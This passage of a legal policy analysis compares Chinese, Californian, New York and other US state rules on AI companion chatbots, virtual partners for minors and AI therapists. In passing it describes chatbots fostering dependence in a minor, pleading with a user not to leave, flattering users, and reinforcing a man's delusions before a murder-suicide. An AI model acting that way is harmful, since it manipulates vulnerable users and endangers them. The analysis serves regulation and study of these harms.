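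Two other changes match concerns that Singer and Sheehan raised in February. They reported the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. The final text no longer requires a human to take over. They also expected regulators to soften the limits on training, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations.

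### "Intimate" and "continuing"

The Measures do not define a virtual intimate relationship. They give relatives and partners as examples and leave the list open, so it is unclear whether a close friend counts.

The structure of Article 14 suggests that ordinary friendship is allowed. After banning intimate relationships, it sets conditions for offering minors "other" anthropomorphic interaction services, which by definition involve continuing emotional interaction. If every warm and lasting relationship counted as intimate, those conditions would apply to hardly any services. Article 6 also encourages services that care for children, and parents would have little need to block particular characters if minors could not have any.

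A regulator concerned about dependence, however, could argue that "intimate" describes how close a relationship is, and that a friend who knows all of a child's secrets qualifies. The open list leaves room for this reading. A cautious provider might then remove every friendly character from its minor mode, including some that the law allows.

Even the ban's named examples are ambiguous. Chinese speakers often call an unrelated young woman "elder sister", so a character with that name might be a virtual relative or just a friendly tutor. A "grandma" who reads bedtime stories to a child fits the ban's wording much better than a nameless confidant does, though the confidant may well make the child more dependent.

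The word "continuing" is just as open to interpretation, because the Measures set no number of sessions or days. Han Kun uses it to distinguish a one-off customer service chat from long-term emotional companionship. Most hard cases fall between these, such as someone who talks to an assistant about a divorce for one long night, or who returns every Sunday for ten minutes of comfort.

They also do not make clear whether "continuing" describes what a service is built to do or how a particular user uses it. If it describes the service's design, the trigger is close to capability-based and could cover any assistant with memory and a warm manner. If it describes use, a provider can learn that the Measures apply only by monitoring how each user's conversations develop. Geopolitechs had already called "emotional interaction" more of a descriptive concept than a fully defined legal term. A provider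 can avoid the uncertainty by withdrawing features, as Doubao and Qwen did. According to Xinhua, Yuanbao, a third large assistant, did the same.

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. Singer and Sheehan note that when China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, a detailed national standard took effect the same day. The standards committee had invited proposals for a standard to accompany the companion rules. But the Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reports that on the day those rules took effect, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, still listed supporting standards and more detailed supervision among the next steps.

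### The criticisms of Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin

董 and 汪, Xiamen University scholars who want the law to cover only services built mainly around lasting emotional relationships, suggest four signs of such a service. The system interacts repeatedly with the same user, adapts to that user's history or preferences, goes beyond a task to offer comfort or companionship, and has the relationship itself as its main purpose. A service need not show all four signs, but the scholars do not say how many are enough. The signs are still more useful than the word "continuing" alone.

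Their proposed text for Article 2 would also use roles to decide which services the rules cover. It lists services that simulate relatives, teachers and students, or colleagues, alongside AI pets, virtual idols and non-medical emotional counselling. It then excludes auxiliary tools that explain schoolwork. An AI maths teacher with a name, a personality and a memory of last week's mistakes seems to fit both the list and the exclusion. Naming roles would make it clearer that the rules cover virtual relatives, but it would create a new dispute about whether they cover tutors.

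A second criticism concerns who is responsible. The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to offer these services, and the final text dropped even that definition. 董 and 汪 point out that one company may train a language model while another uses it to build a companion app. Article 11, which regulates training data, could apply to the first company, while the duties to respond to crises and let users leave make more sense for the second.

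They would define both types of company and hold the model's developer responsible for what the app does only to the extent that the developer knew about the use and could control it. A developer that supplied a general model without knowing about the companion app would have basic safety duties. One that knew users were in danger and kept supplying the model could be liable. This seems fair, and would give developers a reason to notice when a customer is building virtual partners for minors.

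董 and 汪 also object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone. Minors and older people get special protection, while only the general rules apply to an adult with a serious mental illness. 董 and 汪 describe an American lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of a 56-year-old man with a history of self-harm and mental illness, who killed his mother and himself. China's Civil Code already uses both age and mental condition to determine whether people can make legal decisions for themselves.

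The proposed remedy is modelled on a practice in finance, where firms assess an investor's risk tolerance before selling certain products. Before a user opened a customised romantic companion or a highly immersive role-play, the provider would assess the user's digital literacy, cognition and level of risk. The provider could then limit some functions, repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed and let the user appeal to a human reviewer.

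The gap is real, but the remedy would require companion companies to collect information about users' mental health, which is among the most sensitive data they could hold. The scholars recognise this danger and would forbid using the results for pricing or commercial profiling. Their draft clauses also conflict with their stated aim that a designated contact person should help the user without controlling access, because the clauses require that person's consent before a provider offers emotional companionship to someone with a mental health problem.

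### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

On 3 April 2026, a week before it issued the Measures, the CAC published separate draft rules on digital virtual humans. These are computer-generated figures that look human and may speak, move or interact, whether software or a real person controls them. GDN Online reports that the draft would require prominent labels and forbid digital humans from providing "virtual intimate relationships" to anyone under 18. This ban, which uses the same phrase as the Measures, would thus cover some figures controlled by people.

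Han Kun says the Measures address the risk of an AI behaving like a person, while the draft virtual human rules address the risk of a user mistaking a figure for a particular person. The draft would therefore require consent to use someone's face or voice and would regulate the use of dead people's likenesses. An animated companion could fall under both, but a text-only boyfriend would fall under the Measures alone. Han Kun notes that text may carry the greater emotional risk because users can imagine whatever they want.

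The virtual human rules would also spread responsibility more widely than the Measures, which direct their duties at providers and app stores. The draft rules would place duties on technology suppliers, service providers, the people or businesses that use the service, and the platforms that distribute the result. Chen summarises the principle as final responsibility resting with whoever actually controls the figure. The rules could therefore cover someone who uses a company's tools to create a virtual girlfriend and publishes it for teenagers. The comment period ended on 6 May, and the rules were still a draft on 5 August 2026, when Chen called for their prompt adoption.

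### The test case under the Measures

Once the 16-year-old's assistant agrees to be her boyfriend, it is a virtual partner in any ordinary sense. The ban does not distinguish between roles the provider advertises and roles the user requests. The provider's system accepted the role and kept it up for weeks, which seems enough to count as providing a virtual partner, even though the provider could argue that it offered an assistant and she created the boyfriend herself.

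It is harder to say when the ban starts to apply. Article 14 binds only providers of anthropomorphic interaction services, and a general-purpose assistant counts as such a service only if its emotional interaction is continuing. If that depends on how each person uses the assistant, the ban may not apply when the assistant first takes on the role of partner or relative, but only as the relationship develops. The ban would then lose much of the advantage of a role-based rule, which is that the regulator can act before the user becomes dependent. If it is enough that the assistant was built with memory and an affectionate style, the ban applies immediately, but so do all the other duties, even for people who use the assistant only for tasks such as finding recipes.

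The provider must also have identified her as a minor. A false birth date would not clearly excuse the provider, since Article 14 requires effective measures to identify minors, not just a question at registration. Weeks of talk about school and homework would give it good reason to check her age.

The assistant probably also breaks Article 19 when it pleads with her to stay, if "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. A provider could argue that she was only being polite and could have closed the app at any time. If she had asked for a best friend instead, the ban would probably not apply, and at 16 she would not need her parents' consent. The rules on leaving, reminders and content harmful to minors would still protect her.

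Article 14 does not apply to the woman of 30. She may keep her AI boyfriend, but the provider must still let her leave, remind her of the time and respond if she is in danger. If she were 75 and had asked the assistant to speak as her late husband, the December draft would have forbidden it. The final text allows it, with a warning about the risks.

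## Bans on AI systems acting as therapists or other licensed professionals

China's role-based rule concerns partners and relatives, but American states most often restrict AI systems that act as therapists. Utah, Nevada, Illinois and California passed the first of these laws in 2025. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). All of these laws are in effect except Rhode Island's, which takes effect in January 2027.

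Laws that news reports tend to describe as bans on AI therapy differ widely in what they forbid. A law can forbid a chatbot from claiming a professional title or licence. It can forbid companies from offering therapy through a chatbot, whatever they call it. Or it can forbid therapeutic communication, the kind of conversation a therapist has with a client, even if nobody mentions therapy.

### The four laws of 2025

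The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) mainly restricts the professional titles that AI systems can use. California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain words and letters implying that they may practise a health profession. AB 489 makes those rules enforceable against companies whose AI uses the same terms in advertising or operation. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill's author wanted people to be able to trust that a "nurse advice" chat box has a licensed human nurse behind it.

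Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Because the ban applies to the service itself, a company can't avoid it by renaming its AI therapist a wellness guide.

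The Illinois act also restricts therapeutic communication, which it defines to include offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress. The restriction binds only licensed professionals, and the definition covers only clinical or professional settings, so it does not forbid most AI companions. A therapist is not allowed to let a chatbot comfort her clients between sessions, but a client can still seek the same comfort from a general-purpose assistant.

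The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI providers from stating or implying that their systems are therapists, counsellors or psychiatrists, or that they can provide professional mental health care. Its ban on services is narrower and covers only systems "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as such care if a person did it. The bill also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of their counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

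Utah regulates AI therapy chatbots rather than banning them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (HB 452, 2025) applies to chatbots that hold therapist-like conversations, if the company claims or a reasonable person would believe that they can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' conversations or use them to target advertisements for other products.

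Three invented sentences from a chatbot show how differently these laws apply.

| Sentence | California | Nevada | Illinois | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm Dr Lee, a licensed psychologist." | Forbidden | Forbidden if the provider knowingly caused it | Probably forbidden as an offer of therapy | Conflicts with the duty to disclose that it is an AI |
| "I'm an AI, and I can give you therapy for your depression." | Forbidden only if an older title rule covers the wording | Forbidden if the provider knowingly caused it | Forbidden | Allowed, with disclosures and limits on data use |
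| "You said everyone at work hates you. What evidence is there against that?" | Allowed | Allowed unless the system was specifically programmed to provide care | Unclear | Allowed, with duties if people would reasonably take it for therapy |

The third sentence resembles an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people check distressing thoughts against the evidence, but a sensible friend might ask the same question. The sentence doesn't include a professional title or an offer of treatment, so a legal test for whether the chatbot is practising therapy has to be based on the purpose of the service or the rest of the conversation.

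### The statutes of 2026

Tennessee's rule, which takes up less than a page, bars companies from advertising or representing to the public that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. The law gives injured people a private right of action (LexBlog, 2026). According to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, Maine followed Illinois in forbidding anyone to offer therapy that a licensed professional does not deliver.

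The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) restricts how licensed professionals use AI and what everyone else may claim about it. Professionals may let AI take part in therapeutic communication only if they are interacting with the client and the system at the same time. A company may not suggest that its system's output comes from a licensed therapist, has a therapist's endorsement or is equivalent to a therapist's services, and it may not say that the system provides psychotherapy. It also may not lead users to believe that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. A chatbot that promised to keep secrets "just as your therapist would" would probably break this rule. Becker's Behavioral Health says that the law "prohibits AI therapy chatbots", which overstates its effect on companies.

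Vermont comes closest to regulating the conversation. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) does not require a clinical or professional setting and applies directly to companies. But it defines mental health services as those provided through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. If a court reads "and" as requiring both, the ban won't cover a chatbot that regularly consoles and advises people but never settles on a diagnosis or treatment.

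Many of the new companion laws also restrict claims that a chatbot is a professional. By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion laws and at least eight had separate laws on mental health chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Colorado's companion law, which applies from January 2027, covers more professions than most. It bars operators from presenting a chatbot as a licensed health care, legal, mental health or dietary professional (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *HB 26-1263*, 2026).

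When a user creates a therapist character, small differences in a law's wording determine who is responsible. Nevada's rule covers a chatbot's statements only if the provider "knowingly" caused or programmed them. Idaho's rule is narrower still (Idaho Legislature, 2026). From July 2027, an operator breaks it only by "knowingly and intentionally" causing a chatbot to state "explicitly" that it is designed to provide professional care. If a user publishes a character called Dr Lee, the provider could say it never intended the chatbot to make that claim. AB 489's own text has no such knowledge requirement, so it is better suited to platforms where users write the personas.

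Connecticut has the most demanding clause, but it covers only minors. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires operators, from January 2027, to take measures to prevent an AI companion from offering mental health services to anyone the operator has reason to believe is under 18. These services include counselling and anything else for which a human would need a licence. The act exempts companions designed to provide such services if their developers follow clinical best practices and establish who is accountable for harm. The companion must also state at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and the company may not market it as a substitute for one.

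### Why "therapist" is easier to define than "partner"

A regulator can check whether a therapist has a licence. Licensing law also defines what each profession does, so legislators can borrow its definitions. Nevada's ban applies to services that would be professional care if a human provided them, and it uses the state's existing definitions of psychology, social work, and marriage and family therapy. China had no comparable body of law to draw on when it banned virtual partners for minors.

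Licensed professions also already have regulators who can enforce these bans. California's licensing boards pursue people who pretend to be doctors, and AB 489 lets them seek injunctions against AI companies. Illinois's department that regulates professions can investigate violations and impose fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada's maximum is $15,000 and Utah's is $2,500. These amounts are small for a large provider, but they can add up if each conversation counts as a violation.

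These advantages are greatest for titles, because a licence establishes who may treat patients but doesn't distinguish treatment from ordinary kindness. Illinois had to exempt clergy and peer supporters (people who use their own experience of mental illness or recovery to encourage others). Both may listen to the same troubles as a therapist and respond in much the same way. The setting and the fee usually make clear which kind of help a person is offering, but a chatbot can provide a recipe, sympathy and something close to therapy in the same conversation.

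### The same support without the title

Suppose the 16-year-old in the test case tells her AI boyfriend that she has panic attacks before school. It teaches her a breathing exercise, asks what she is afraid of and checks each evening how she coped. AB 489 doesn't apply because the companion claims no health title. Nevada's service ban doesn't apply either, because nobody specifically programmed the companion to provide mental health care.

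The outcome in Illinois is harder to predict. The assistant may be providing a service that improves her mental health, but the act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. A book of breathing exercises clearly qualifies, but the act doesn't specify whether a system that asks follow-up questions and remembers the answers counts as "material". In Connecticut, the clause on minors could apply if the operator had reason to know her age. But the definition of mental health services refers to a patient's "psychiatric disability", so the operator could argue that it doesn't cover calming a nervous pupil.

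Adding a disclaimer can make such arguments easier for companies. Colorado exempts self-help, coaching, journaling and other wellness tools if they do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. A tool that treats depression is not exempt even with the notice. But a journaling app could probably comply by showing the notice above the table's question about colleagues, and the conversation would be the same as without it.

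A disclaimer corrects a false belief about credentials, which matters if someone would otherwise stop looking for a doctor, but it doesn't improve the advice. Utah's test depends less on labels because it is also based on what a reasonable person would believe about the chatbot. A notice might not outweigh weeks of conversations that feel like therapy. The disadvantage is that a company may find it hard to know in advance whether a reasonable person would take its chatbot for a therapist.

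### Access to care

The main objection to these laws is that they may take help from people who have no other source of it. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a new, safe and effective treatment. According to DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026), 47% of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers. About 16% of people have used a consumer AI tool to look for information about their mental health, including more than a quarter of those aged 18 to 29.

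The best evidence that these bans could block useful treatment comes from a 2025 Dartmouth study. DHInsights reports that a therapy system built entirely on generative AI significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, as well as the risk of eating disorders. This weakens any claim that AI therapy cannot work. But the system was built for therapy, so the result is little guide to how a general-purpose assistant or companion app would perform, and one study can't establish how well even a purpose-built system would work across the many people who might rely on it.

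Legislators and regulators reply that chatbots are a poor imitation of proper care. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the act, as saying that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". The Colorado senator Judy Amabile addressed the cost argument more directly, describing some AI models as "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care" in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats. Representative Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor of the Colorado law, told DHInsights that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy.

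At a hearing reported by the Nebraska Legislature, the clinical psychologist Mary Pipher warned that children who use chatbots as therapists are "likely to be in a great deal of trouble". In a Harvard survey that DHInsights describes, about one in five people aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health. Most young users had told no adult, so no adult could notice if the advice they got was bad.

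These replies are good arguments against false credentials, but they don't help someone who can't find or afford a therapist. Nevada law requires the state to publish information about free and low-cost services, which helps only where those services have openings. Vermont leaves more room for new treatments by letting companies offer AI mental health services within approved research studies and letting professionals prescribe products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration.

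A person who can't use a therapy chatbot because of a ban would probably turn to a general-purpose assistant, which most of these laws leave available. The bans therefore remove less support than their critics fear, but they may remove the more suitable kind. Nevada's service rule, for example, applies to a chatbot that clinicians have designed and tested for therapy, but not to an assistant that nobody designed for that purpose.

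Utah gives companies an incentive to make their chatbots safer. A company accused of breaking the state's professional licensing law has a defence if it has filed and followed a detailed safety policy. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company puts users' safety before engagement and profit, and how it tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. ITIF describes the involvement of licensed professionals as a requirement of the law, but it is only a condition of this optional defence. The law doesn't require the state to approve policies when companies file them, so a weak one may go unchallenged until someone complains or is hurt.

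## California's capability test and New York's list of forbidden features

Most of the therapist laws do not restrict a general-purpose assistant unless it claims credentials. The companion laws of California and New York are much more likely to cover it, because neither state's definition depends on how the provider markets its product. In 2025 California passed a law that applies broadly but imposes light duties, and in 2026 it added much stricter duties towards children. New York also began with light duties in 2025. Its second law, signed in October 2026, covers nearly every chatbot and forbids twelve kinds of feature for minors.

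### "Capable of meeting a user's social needs"

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under its definition, a companion chatbot is any AI that people can address in everyday language, that replies much as a person would and adapts to what they write, and that can meet their social needs. Nearly every modern chatbot passes the first two parts of this test.

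The law's scope therefore depends mostly on "social needs", a term it does not define. Company, comfort and someone to confide in would presumably count. A system only has to be "capable" of meeting these needs, so it doesn't matter what the provider intended or what most people use the system for.

The definition mentions the abilities to show human-like features and to sustain a relationship across several interactions as ways of meeting social needs. It introduces them with "including by", so it is unclear whether a chatbot must have both or whether they are only examples. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) of the law firm ZwillGen treat memory as necessary. They think the law covers a system that can recall a user's past interactions and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to. On this reading, the law doesn't cover a chatbot that forgets everything after each conversation,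 even if it consoles someone all night. If the two abilities are only examples, the law covers that chatbot too.

Two California Assembly committees describe companion chatbots differently. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill with the same definition, calls them systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated relationships. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) stated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, since many of them use emotional language and recall earlier chats. The definition doesn't mention marketing, so the privacy committee's reading fits it better.

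SB 243 excludes three kinds of product. A bot is exempt if people use it only for customer service, technical assistance, business operations or similar work. A video game character is exempt if it talks only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A stand-alone voice assistant, such as a smart speaker, is exempt if it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions and isn't likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that gained memory and a warm manner through a software update would probably lose its exemption. None of the exclusions covers an assistant that will discuss any topic.

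### What SB 243 requires

The law places duties on operators (California's word for providers), but none of these duties forbids a chatbot from playing a particular role. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not. Every operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol and warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

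If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last duty does not prevent a chatbot from acting as a child's girlfriend, and it may also leave a good deal of sexual role-play in text lawful. Of the conduct that Megan Garcia described to the Senate, SB 243 addresses the chatbot's failure to direct her son to help but not its role as his romantic partner.

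From July 2027, operators must report their number of crisis referrals and describe their protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, and the office publishes the data. The referral counts will be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the detection system is oversensitive, and it doesn't show how many people the system missed.

SB 243 also creates a private right of action, so anyone who suffers a concrete injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed minimum makes it easier to sue when a loss is hard to measure in money. But the plaintiff must still show a breach of one of the law's duties. SB 243 would let a family sue if a chatbot never referred their son to a crisis line and he came to harm as a result, but not merely because the chatbot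 had told him it loved him.

### The veto of AB 1064

California came close to a much stricter law in 2025. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The list included encouraging self-harm, offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, having sexually explicit conversations and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Newsday reports that the state attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation.

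AB 1064 thus used capability to define what companies had to do as well as which products it covered, which made it very hard to comply with. A language model can produce almost any text, and training can make harmful replies rare but can't rule them out. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that general-purpose models could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. It gave the example of ordinary weight-loss tips, which might encourage an eating disorder that the system had no information about.

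Governor Gavin Newsom accepted much of this argument. In his veto message, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but warned that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

The next attempt was a ballot measure on chatbots, proposed early in 2026 by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064. Other child safety groups objected to its contents and to OpenAI's part in writing it, and the two sponsors put it on hold. Legislators then built on its framework in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

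### Adam's Law

Adam's Law (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition but changes operators' duties to children. From July 2027, operators that admit minors must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct. This standard is easier to meet than AB 1064's, because an operator that has carefully trained and tested its system doesn't break the law every time a bad reply gets through.

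Most of the fourteen clauses concern behaviour, such as discouraging a child from taking breaks, flattering them excessively or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. But the law also bars chatbots from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, which is close to a role-based ban on virtual partners. It bars them, too, from claiming to understand the child through a special relationship and from encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support.

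These relationship clauses appear to have entered the bill late, since the privacy committee's July summary doesn't list them. A teachers' union wanted a ban on simulating friendship with children, two child advocacy groups asked for elements of New York's bill, and the committee suggested aligning the two bills. The final text adopts only part of this, forbidding romance but not friendship as such. A chatbot may be a child's friend if it doesn't claim a unique bond or encourage the child to rely on it, though it may be hard to find a close friendship that involves neither.

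The law also limits capability. By default, operators must disable push notifications and cap use at one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also disable memory of earlier conversations, but may leave it on for users aged 16 and 17 if effective safeguards prevent it from weakening the chatbot's other protections. Only a parent can change these settings.

SB 243's child protections depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, so an operator that doesn't ask users' ages has fewer duties. Adam's Law removes this advantage by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Operating systems on phones and computers will supply much of the age information, because another California law requires them to collect ages and pass an age bracket to apps. For chatbots used in a browser, Eichen and Leong expect the attorney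 general's forthcoming social media rules to set the standard. The proposed rules allow facial age estimation but don't accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient.

The timing of the change looks like a drafting oversight. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on conversations with children begin only on 1 July. The law's text therefore appears to leave six months in which operators must establish users' ages but don't have to give three-hour reminders and have no specific duty to prevent sexual content. The suicide protocol and the notice for users who might mistake the chatbot for a human still apply during those months.

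Adam's Law gives public prosecutors a larger part in enforcement and makes private lawsuits harder. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child or parent can sue only for actual harm, with no $1,000 minimum award, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Independent auditors must also check operators' compliance, with the first audits due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of many dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

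### New York's first companion law

The California analysis of AB 1064 explains that New York's 2025 law covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information about the user to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. AB 1064 borrowed this definition, which requires all three. The definition depends more on what a system does than SB 243's does, because a chatbot that could ask about a user's feelings but never does unprompted would not meet it.

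New York's duties resemble California's and apply to users of all ages. An operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026). When the system detects suicidal thoughts, it must refer the user to a crisis service, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*. The law does not stop a companion from acting as a user's partner, friend or grandmother.

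### The twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The system does not have to meet social needs, have memory or simulate a relationship. The systems covered by the 2025 law are a subset of these.

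The law then lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. The table sorts them by type.

| Clause | What the feature does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that the system is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Role claim |
| (b) | States or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure | Role claim |
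| (c) | Gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals | Behaviour |
| (d) | Flatters the user or is sycophantic | Behaviour |
| (e) | Raises the user's emotions without being asked | Behaviour |
| (f) | Uses health or personal information from more than twelve hours ago or from an earlier session | Capability |
| (g) | Deceives minors about the system's mechanical and non-sentient nature | Role claim |
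| (h) | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation | Mainly role claim |
| (i) | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Behaviour |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults | Behaviour |
| (k) | Puts engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails | Behaviour |
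| (l) | Produces or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Behaviour |

The sorting is rough, since clauses (a) and (g) concern what the system claims to be rather than its relationship to the user. They still belong with the role claims because a convincing boyfriend persona usually has to seem alive.

Clause (b) is the broadest role-based rule in either state, and in some ways broader than China's. A company can't avoid it by changing a chatbot's role from boyfriend to best friend, because both are personal relationships. It applies whether the company or the user proposed the role. But "professional relationship" and "authority figure" seem to include teachers. The four characters in Maoxiang's minor mode, all teachers or study helpers, comply with China's rules but could break New York's if they presented themselves as a pupil's tutor. A history app in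 which a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln could violate clause (a).

The drafters evidently wanted a child's chatbot to behave like a tool. Under clause (c), it may explain a poem to a pupil but may not tell her which poem it likes best, even if she asks. Clause (d) forbids any flattery, while California forbids only praise disproportionate to the context. "Good work, that's a clever proof" might be accurate feedback or flattery, and the law contains no test for deciding which.

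Under the 2025 law, memory of personal details helped define a chatbot as a companion, which brought light duties. Clause (f) of the second law instead forbids operators to use such details across sessions with minors, and clause (e) likewise forbids unprompted questions about emotions. These bans would make it difficult for a chatbot to sustain a relationship, whatever its stated role.

The memory limit has drawbacks, however. If a pupil mentioned on Monday that she has dyslexia, an AI tutor could not use that information to adapt its explanations on Tuesday. More seriously, the clause contains no exception for safety. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, the text appears to prevent the system from taking them into account the next day, when he asks something that sounds harmless on its own. Adam's Law avoids this problem because its definition of persistent memory excludes information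 needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law and could sensibly use one to address this problem.

New York's text also lacks California's "reasonable measures" standard. It applies to design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could argue that a single compliment is a mistake rather than a design feature. If a court rejected that argument, the law would raise much the same difficulty as AB 1064, since no provider can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone.

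### Unchecked users and penalties

New York's ban covers users whose age hasn't been verified as well as known minors. An operator may provide the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor and doesn't know that the user is one. An adult who declines an age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

Until detailed regulations are in force, operators can rely on any reasonable method of age assurance. They may accept a user's own word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must generally delete the information used for the check immediately afterward.

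If a proper age check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the operator probably hasn't broken the law, because the definition of a covered minor requires actual knowledge. This rule gives companies a clear way to comply, but a teenager who gets past the check loses all protection. China's Measures leave open whether the operator would be liable in such a case.

The law expressly authorizes only the attorney general to enforce it and creates no private right of action. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't specify whether a violation means one message, one user or one feature, so a large provider's total penalty could range from trivial to ruinous.

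New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about two months after the signing. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse calls this a short turnaround. Providers have to set up age checks in that time and remove the forbidden features for everyone who hasn't passed one. The cheapest way to comply may be to offer a plain version by default and make memory, opinions and personas available only to verified adults.

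### How far each law reaches general-purpose assistants

SB 243 probably covers the leading general-purpose assistants, though Eichen and Leong say only that the definition is likely to capture "some" of them. This uncertainty mattered little while covered operators only had to provide notices and maintain a crisis protocol, but it will matter much more from July 2027, when they must limit children to two hours a day and take measures against simulated romance.

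New York's coverage is clearer and broader. It exempts internal business systems and chatbots that operators offer solely for customer service, efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance. But customer service bots and assistance tools qualify only if they cannot answer questions on other topics. A coding assistant that will also chat about a break-up is therefore not exempt, and the exemption is almost useless for general-purpose assistants.

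Business groups saw this as the bill's main defect. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its comments on an earlier version, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition covered homework tutors, language-learning apps, accessibility tools and coding assistants, none of which, it said, posed the harms of companion chatbots. Some of these tools can qualify for the final law's exemptions if users can't get them to discuss other topics. The rest must comply even if no users confide in them.

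The objection is strong for a vocabulary app but much weaker for general assistants. Adam Raine used a general assistant, and a law limited to dedicated companion apps would not have covered it. New York's broad trigger also means the regulator doesn't have to argue over whether a product is really a companion. But the state combined the broadest trigger with some of the heaviest duties. If clauses (c), (d) and (f) applied only to systems that simulate a relationship, and the clauses on self-harm, secrecy and sexual content applied to all chatbots, the law would burden ordinary tools less and still cover the worst conduct in every chatbot.

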